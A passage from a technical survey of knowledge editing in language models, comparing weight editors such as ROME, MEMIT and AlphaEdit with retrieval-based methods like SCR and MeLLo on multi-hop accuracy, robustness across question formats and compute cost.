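| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

When a question combines two facts, edits to early layers work better for the first fact and edits to late layers work better for the second. For example, one edit to a second fact moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the test question is which country the tallest building in the world is in. ROME ties the change to the key that the model produces when it processes "Burj Khalifa", but the question doesn't contain that name. The edit can take effect only if the model has identified the building before the edited layer,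 which it has seldom done by layer 5.

Two-step scores understate the effect of the edited layer, because late edits also generalize badly. When the second fact is edited, two-step accuracy is 5% of the accuracy on the edited fact alone at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20. For edits to the first fact, this ratio falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20.

No single layer suits both positions, so He, Chen and colleagues wrote each fact into several layers. Using six layers raised the average of the two scores on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, and all of the gain came from edits to the second fact. However, specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became very repetitive.

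*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) similarly argues that an edit updates the stored fact but leaves the pathways that use the fact misaligned. It proposes tracing those pathways and editing along them.

Questions become harder still when they depend on several edits. *ACE* (2025) breaks down MQuAKE results by the number of edited facts. In GPT-J, MEMIT's accuracy fell from 64.3% with one edited fact to 8.2% with four, and AlphaEdit's fell from 47.2% to 29.0%. In the newer Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 27.3%. These scores aren't comparable with the original MQuAKE results, which are much lower, because the unedited models averaged more than 98% in this setup.

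### Splitting the question

MeLLo splits the question into subquestions and checks each partial answer against the store, rather than searching for everything at once, which makes answers slower. For the currency question, the first check replaces "United States" with "Syria". The next subquestion, "What is the currency of Syria?", includes the country name missing from the original question, so the retriever can now find an edit to Syria's currency if there is one.

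MeLLo needs no training and no access to the weights, so it works with models available only as online services. According to *MQuAKE*, it outperformed earlier editors by a large margin, and its results improved with more capable models such as GPT-3.5.

The method depends on the model splitting the question in the right places. In the *WALL-E* case, a model might write "Where is the studio that made WALL-E based?" This skips the film's creator, so the search may miss both edits, and the model would then answer "Emeryville". *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* addresses this failure by guiding how the model divides the question. It also reports a stricter score that requires the model's steps to match the expected chain exactly, which excludes correct answers reached through wrong steps.

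Other successors focus on how the model reasons after retrieval. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) tests whether a model can reason from the right facts when they are mixed with irrelevant ones. It adds up to two distractors for each fact the question needs, so a four-step question can have eight. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains the model to write out its reasoning from the edit and the question before it answers.

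Older MQuAKE scores for large stores of edits may understate how well an editor did. An edit made for one question could change the correct answer to another, which made some reference answers wrong. The MQuAKE researchers corrected their set of 3,000 cases in September 2024.

### One stored fact or two

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how well retrieval handles questions that require reasoning from an edited fact. Ren and colleagues measured portability in Llama-3.1-8B after sequential editing, and the table shows their results in percent.

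| Test set | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 3.7 | 8.6 | 46.4 |
| WikiData-counterfact | 3.9 | 8.1 | 32.9 |

ROME and MEMIT scored zero because the edited models had collapsed by then. But weight editing has low portability even before damage from repeated edits accumulates. After a single zsRE edit, portability was 9% for ROME, 10% for AlphaEdit and 13% for MEMIT, although all three methods reproduced about 80% of the edits.

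Thede and colleagues found that retrieval left accuracy on two-step questions close to its level before any updates. The two entries retrieved for each question included the first fact needed less than half of the time, the second even less often, and both for only 10% of questions. When the models had both facts, they were about as accurate as when they had only the first. Thede and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine retrieved facts unless they are trained to do so.

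The two results are compatible because a portability question usually depends on one edit, as the currency question does, whereas every two-step question in WikiBigEdit depends on two. For example, the question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after needs one stored fact about podcasts and another about the iPod, which the question doesn't mention.

SCR's 46.4% portability score covers more than two-step questions, because portability also includes aliases and reversed relations, which can require little reasoning. SCR also searched only about 1,300 facts, while the WikiBigEdit store grew to 506,035. Thede and colleagues didn't test a method that splits the question, though such a method would address the missing link directly.

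Search doesn't seem to limit SCR's portability. When its store grew from 100 to 1,000 facts, reliability fell, but portability stayed about the same, at 43% and 45% with three facts retrieved per question. The selection step may cause some of the failures. The sentence about DiCaprio's citizenship doesn't state a currency, so a model that follows SCR's selection instruction literally will reject the fact it needs.

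In the experiment that gave SCR's retrieved facts to edited models, AlphaEdit with SCR was about as reliable after 1,000 edits as SCR alone, but its portability was 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for SCR alone. The edited model could still repeat a fact from the prompt but was worse at reasoning from it, and a test of single facts would have missed this damage.

### Models that reason before they answer

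Written steps helped ROME on MQuAKE, so models that always reason at length before answering might be easier to edit. Ren and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table gives results on zsRE, in percent.

| Method | Reliability, single edits | Portability, single edits | Reliability, sequential edits | Portability, sequential edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
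| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

After a single edit, ROME's portability was twice as high as in Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the result from MQuAKE. But its reliability was less than half as high, and AlphaEdit's reliability fell by almost as much. Reasoning may help a model use an edit, but it also gives the model more chances to stop using it.

Ren and colleagues report that the edited model often begins with the new answer and then returns to older knowledge as it reasons. One edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model reasoned that Hornax must be the star's name and answered "Hercules", the true constellation. Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert?", rejected the name and settled on the Frankish king Clovis I, which was neither the edited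 answer nor the original one, Oedipus. In a third case, the model lost track of the question. Ren and colleagues don't give counts, so the share of failures that end in the old answer is unclear.

One possible explanation is that ROME optimizes only for the words directly after the prompt, whereas a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens and restate the question several times. Each restatement can bring back associations that the edit didn't change. With retrieval, the new fact stays in the prompt, where the model can refer to it throughout.

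Models may also reject the test edits because many are absurd, such as the claim that a Frankish king was the father of Eteocles. A model that checks its claims might accept a true correction more readily. The absurdity can't be the whole explanation, though, since SCR reached 90% on the same dataset.

*CRANE* (2026) describes a similar conflict in reasoning models that also process images. When an edit contradicts an image, the model can reject the edit during reasoning, even if the weights store it correctly. *CRANE* therefore evaluates the whole chain of reasoning, not only the final answer.

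### Edits that depend on how the question is asked

Even without long reasoning, an edited model can give the new answer in one format and the old one in another. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this surface compliance. They edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and two newer weight editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They then asked each question in open form and as a choice between the old and new answers. In some tests they also added text to the prompt supporting one of the answers. The table shows how often the model gave or chose the new answer, in percent.

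| Model | Open question | Choice | Choice, text supports old answer | Choice, text supports new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

After editing with RLEdit, the model gave the new answer to 72.5% of the open questions but chose it only 41.9% of the time when the old answer was also an option. With UltraEdit, it chose the new answer only slightly more often than the unedited model did. When Gu and colleagues added "uncertain" as a third option, the model chose the new answer less often after editing with either method than it had before.

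AlphaEdit did well on both formats, but text supporting the old answer reduced its score from 79.4% to 5.9%. An operator who combines an edited model with a document search should therefore remove outdated documents, since one of them could cause the model to return the old answer. The unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when the prompt contained text supporting it, more often than any edited model did without such text.

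Gu and colleagues interpret surface compliance as a sign that editing has not replaced the model's internal belief. The results support the narrower conclusion that the edits depend on the form of the question. A multiple-choice question lists the old answer as an option, which may be enough to revive the old association. The experiment did not test ROME, MEMIT or any editor with an external memory.

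Repeated changes to the same facts made the edits weaker. Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with false ones in a second round of editing, then edited the first set back in during a third. AlphaEdit's model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third.

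## When each approach costs less, and designs that combine them

Weight editing takes extra time once per edit, while retrieval takes extra time on every question, so weight editing takes less time in total once enough questions follow each edit. In timings from one 8-billion-parameter model, about 15 questions per edit are enough, but other reasonable assumptions give values from 3 to more than 150. These figures don't account for accuracy, which usually matters more than the time saved.

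### The break-even number of questions

For either approach, the total time is

T = S + N × e + Q × t

where S is the setup time, N the number of edits, e the edit time, Q the number of questions and t the inference time. Setting the two totals equal and solving for Q gives the break-even number:

Q = [(S_w − S_r) + N × (e_w − e_r)] / (t_r − t_w)

The letters w and r stand for weight editing and retrieval. Retrieval takes less time below this number, and weight editing takes less above it. Q counts every question, including those unrelated to any edit, because a retrieval-based editor has to check them all.

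Ren and colleagues timed AlphaEdit and SCR on Llama-3.1-8B. An AlphaEdit edit took 14.07 seconds and an SCR edit almost none. With 1,000 edits, an answer took 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit and 1.75 with SCR, a difference of 0.92. Leaving out setup,

Q = 1,000 × 14.07 / 0.92 ≈ 15,300

The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions, always for 1,000 edits.

| Assumption | Setup and editing time | Extra time per question with retrieval | Break-even questions |
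|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit and SCR as timed | 3.9 hours | 0.92 s | 15,300 |
| 40 hours of setup added | 43.9 hours | 0.92 s | 172,000 |
| Setup with a reduced sample added | 4.0 hours | 0.92 s | 15,700 |
| MEMIT in one batch instead of AlphaEdit | 0.7 to 1.6 hours | 0.92 s | 2,900 to 6,100 |
| SCR's first call stops after the fact | 3.9 hours | 0.32 s | 44,000 |
| Retrieval without a second model call | 3.9 hours | 0.09 s | 156,000 |
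| 40 hours of setup, no second model call | 43.9 hours | 0.09 s | 1.8 million |

The 40 hours is Gupta and colleagues' figure for computing MEMIT's original covariance matrices for Llama-2-7B. Using their recommended sample would cut this to about six minutes and hardly change the result.

MEMIT's time is given as a range because the insertion time for smaller batches is uncertain. Finding the target vectors for 1,000 facts takes about 39 minutes, but the published insertion time of 54 minutes is for 10,000 facts. The lower figure applies if insertion time shrinks in proportion to batch size, and the upper figure applies if it doesn't shrink at all.

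The last two rows use SCR's extra time minus the time to generate a second output of 50 tokens. This difference is small and sensitive to noise in the timings, so the break-even numbers in those rows are rough.

Only the first row compares two methods timed in the same study. The setup and MEMIT times come from different GPUs and older models, so the other rows show only the direction and rough size of each effect. An operator can get a better estimate by timing ten edits and a hundred questions on their own machine.

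The timings also assume that a card answers one question at a time. If a server could process 16 questions together in the time it takes to process one, the extra card time per question would fall to a sixteenth and the break-even number would rise to about 245,000. Users would still wait 0.92 seconds longer for each answer. An operator who cares mainly about response time may prefer weight editing even well below the break-even number, since the edits can run overnight.

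### Time per correct answer and the price of an error

Dividing inference time by reliability gives the time per correct answer about an edited fact. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit was 74.0% reliable and SCR 84.8%, so AlphaEdit takes 0.83/0.740 = 1.12 seconds per correct answer and SCR takes 1.75/0.848 = 2.06 seconds. AlphaEdit is still faster, but by a smaller ratio. If every question concerns an edited fact, AlphaEdit needs about 20,200 questions to make up for its edit time on this measure, instead of 15,300.

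This measure counts a wrong answer only as wasted time. Asking again wouldn't help, because a model that uses greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose instead that each error is as bad as losing c seconds of card time. An answer about an edited fact then takes the equivalent of 0.83 + 0.26c seconds on average with AlphaEdit and 1.75 + 0.152c seconds with SCR. The two are equal when c is 8.5, which is about half a cent of card time if a card rents for $2 an hour. If errors are worse than that, SCR has the lower total even when AlphaEdit's edit time is left out.

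SCR looks less favorable when few questions concern edits. If one question in a hundred does, SCR takes 92 extra seconds per hundred questions and avoids 0.108 errors on average. The extra time is then justified only if an error costs at least about 47 cents.

That calculation leaves out damage to unrelated answers. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's model answered 9.7% of the locality questions correctly and SCR 17.2%, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model in the main test. These questions are unusually hard for the model, so the gap may differ in ordinary use. But even a small gap can outweigh the difference in reliability. If 100 of 10,000 questions concern edited facts, SCR's higher reliability gives 11 more correct answers, while a gap of one percentage point on the other 9,900 questions amounts to 99 correct answers.

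### A few stable corrections to a heavily used model

Suppose a model answers a million questions a day and needs ten corrections that will stay valid for a year. AlphaEdit would take 141 seconds to make them, plus at most 40 hours of setup. Based on measurements with a small store, SCR would add about 0.84 seconds to each question, or 234 hours of card time a day. Even if setup took the full 40 hours, AlphaEdit would have used less card time than SCR after about four hours of traffic.

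SCR reproduced 97% of the facts after ten edits and AlphaEdit reproduced 83%, but ten corrections are few enough for the operator to test individually, change the settings for any that fail, and start again from the original weights. The tests should include plenty of questions unrelated to the corrections, since a side effect in this model would affect many users.

The strongest alternative to weight editing here is to put all ten facts at the start of every prompt. They would take about 136 tokens, and with prompt caching the model would process them only once. This method needs no setup and makes a correction easy to withdraw. But it places ten irrelevant sentences before almost every question, which may affect the answers. Weight editing is a reasonable choice in this case if it passes the operator's tests.

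### A daily stream of changes

If 200 facts change and users ask 20,000 questions each day, AlphaEdit would take 47 minutes a day to make the edits, while SCR would add 5.1 hours a day to answering. That is 100 questions per edit, well above the break-even ratio, so weight editing would save 4.3 hours of card time a day.

Retrieval is still the better choice. The model would pass 1,000 edits in five days and 5,000 in 25 days, and Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's scores had dropped sharply by 5,000 edits. Restoring the original weights and repeating every edit would then take 19.5 hours. The time saved by editing the weights is worth less than $9 a day at $2 an hour, which hardly justifies having to monitor a model that may fail. With fewer than about 3,060 questions a day, retrieval would also take less time.

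*DOW-KE* (2026) likewise considers external memory well suited to edits that arrive one by one and must take effect immediately, but warns that every edit adds to the storage and routing work. This growth is small for a text store of this size. A year of changes adds 73,000 facts. Their embeddings take up about 224 MB, and searching them exactly takes less than 1% of the operations needed to process one token. The greater concern is that the retriever will confuse similar facts, so the operator should delete sentences that later changes have replaced.

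### A model available only through an interface

Customers who can access a model only through a commercial interface cannot use weight editing, GRACE or HoReN. They can still put facts in the prompt, and the relevant cost is then the price of the tokens.

*AB-RAG* (2026), which adapts the amount of retrieval to each question, used a Claude Haiku model priced at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to 1,000 ten-token questions with 50-token answers. It uses the token counts estimated earlier and assumes no discount for caching.

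| Method | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| No added facts | $0.26 |
| Two retrieved facts | $0.29 |
| SCR, three retrieved facts | $0.50 |
| IKE, 32 demonstrations | $1.15 |
| A thousand facts in every prompt | $13.85 |

SCR costs almost twice as much as sending the question alone, but the difference is only 24 cents per thousand questions. Checking the model's confidence can cost more. *AB-RAG* had no access to token probabilities, so it estimated confidence by generating three answers per question, which took about 600 calls for 200 questions. Each call sent evidence passages and returned a short answer, and input made up most of the bill.

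Prices vary between models, but token counts predict the bill well. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) measured the cost of answering questions with five retrieved passages and the older model gpt-4o-mini. A thousand questions cost 10.5 to 12 cents at the standard rate and about half that at the batch rate. Estimates from the published prices were within 4% of the measured costs.

Retrieving whole documents uses many more tokens than retrieving single facts. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), three systems that searched only once used 4,900 to 6,500 tokens per question. An agent that explored the files itself used 226,000 with the smallest collection and 343,000 with a larger one. At $1 per million tokens, 1,000 questions would cost about $5.80 with BM25, a keyword search, and at least $226 with the agent. On the smallest collection, the agent scored 77.4 and BM25 scored 74.7. An operator whose corrections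 each fit in one sentence has little reason to pay for an agent to search files.

### Retrieval added to an edited model

A possible reason to use both approaches for the same facts is that retrieval could supply an answer when an edit fails. Ren and colleagues gave edited models the facts that SCR retrieved, and the table shows the resulting reliability in percent.

| Edits | SCR alone | AlphaEdit + SCR | MEMIT + SCR | ROME + SCR | WISE + SCR |
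|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 |
| 1,000 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.8 |

Retrieval helps an edited model only while the model still works. After 1,000 edits, retrieval raised AlphaEdit's reliability from 74.0% to 85.3%. But SCR reached 84.8% with the original weights, so editing added only 0.5 percentage points. The combination also lowered portability, as seen earlier, and reduced locality from 17.2% to 13.8%. It takes both AlphaEdit's time per edit and SCR's time per question.

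An operator could instead write the most frequently needed facts into the weights and keep the rest in the store. This would save little time, because the system would still have to check the store for every question. The lower portability also suggests that the edited model would reason less well from the facts left in the store.

### EngramEdit: editing a lookup memory built into the model

Some recent models contain a memory indexed by exact sequences of tokens, called n-grams. At each token, the model looks up a learned vector for each of the sequences formed by the last two, three and four tokens, and combines these vectors with the rest of its computation. A lookup reads only a few vectors, so the memory can be very large without adding much computation. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, including 31.4 billion in this memory.

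Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change the vectors in this memory and leave the rest of the model as it was. For the Humphrey edit, their method works as follows:

1. The model writes four rephrasings of the question, with different words before "Watts Humphrey".
2. Gradient descent finds one change to the memory's output at "Humphrey" that makes the new answer probable in all five wordings. This resembles ROME's search for a value.
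3. The method lists the n-grams that end at "Humphrey" in each wording and calculates how much to change each one's vector.

The last step solves

minimize ‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A stands for one wording and each column for one n-gram, with a 1 where the wording contains the n-gram. The rows of U are the changes uⱼ to the n-gram vectors, and the rows of B are the changes needed in the memory's output. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common n-grams, because unrelated texts are more likely to contain them.

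Using several rephrasings of a question helps the edit carry over to new wordings. Suppose every word is one token and none of the n-grams is common. With the published settings, the penalties for n-grams of two, three and four tokens are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06. If the method used only the original question, "Watts Humphrey" would receive 8% of the required change, "did Watts Humphrey" 31% and "university did Watts Humphrey" 57%. A question with different words before the name would get only the 8%. If the method uses five wordings that share only "Watts Humphrey", that n-gram's share rises to 31%, because it helps to meet all five targets. A new wording then receives more of the change, and it may also match one of the longer n-grams.

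After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, EngramEdit's generalization was 75.0% without rephrasings and 97.0% with them. Efficacy was 99.5%, and specificity was 85.2%, compared with 86.8% before editing. MoEEdit, a weight editor designed for models of this type, reached 67.1% for generalization and 63.5% for specificity. After 5,000 edits, the model edited with EngramEdit kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

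These CounterFact scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, and the study's zsRE scores use teacher forcing. Its MQuAKE test is stricter because the model has to generate its answers. EngramEdit's model correctly answered 36.9% of two-step questions, 20.1% of three-step questions and 15.1% of four-step questions when it wrote out its reasoning. The best competing scores were 12.6%, 4.6% and 9.7%. Without written steps, EngramEdit scored below 10% in every group. Writing the steps probably helps because it puts each intermediate subject's name into the text, and the model can use that name to look up the edited vectors.

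Like GRACE, EngramEdit stores changes outside the main computation, but it needs no similarity threshold because it matches exact token sequences. Its lookup time should therefore barely grow with the number of edits. Storage does grow, because each edited n-gram needs its own vector. The Humphrey edit could involve 11 n-grams, and at 3,072 32-bit numbers per vector, their vectors would take up about 135 KB, more than 40 times as much as a text embedding.

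Exact matching can also miss rephrased prompts. About 2% of them contained none of the n-grams edited for their fact, and these prompts accounted for half of the generalization failures. A nickname could cause the same problem. More importantly, EngramEdit works only in models that have such a memory. Cai and colleagues tested it on one model against other editors that change parameters, so their results don't show whether it would do better than a text store.

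### Moving stored facts into the weights later

An operator could also keep new facts as text at first and train the model on them later. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the training overnight for a coding assistant. A language model extracts facts from the day's conversations and writes roughly 20 short exchanges for each fact. The system then trains a LoRA adapter on these exchanges and clears the old conversations from the prompt.

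The method was tested on ten simulated software projects with 1,146 questions. The model answered 11.8% correctly with no information about the project and 90.1% with the original conversation in the prompt. The trained adapter reached 80.4% without any of that text. Repeated summaries, a common way to shorten long conversations, retained only 36.8% after three rounds.

The adapter scored highest on user preferences (94.3%) and lower on project facts (78.2%). Training it takes much more compute than a ROME edit, since each project required about 18,000 exchanges and eight passes through them. Dennis and colleagues trained each adapter once on all the material, so they didn't test what would happen after many successive nights of training. Summaries are also a weak baseline, because they discard details that a searchable store would keep.

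Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, tested successive updates. The model receives a text with new information, writes questions the text would help answer, and answers them with the text in its prompt. Training then adjusts the model to give similar outputs without the text. This training changes only the MLPs, either by adding a correction to existing matrices or by making the MLPs slightly wider.

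The main measure is the share of the text's benefit that remains after the text is removed. If a model answered 20% of questions without the text and 90% with it, a score of 88.9% would mean that it answered about 82% without the text after training. The wider version of Cortex reached 88.9% after 50 successive factual edits to a 14-billion-parameter model, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on other questions. AlphaEdit scored 22.7% and 96.0% on the same two measures. Fifty edits are too few to show whether Cortex avoids the failures that appear after thousands. Each update to the wider version also adds a little computation to every later token.

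Moving facts into the weights makes answering faster only if the system no longer has to search for them. In the case with 200 changes a day, the operator could keep the current day's facts in a cached prompt of about 2,700 tokens and train the model on them each night. The system would then need neither a retriever nor a second model call. The operator would still need to keep the original sentences, because withdrawing a fact or moving to a new model would require retraining on them.
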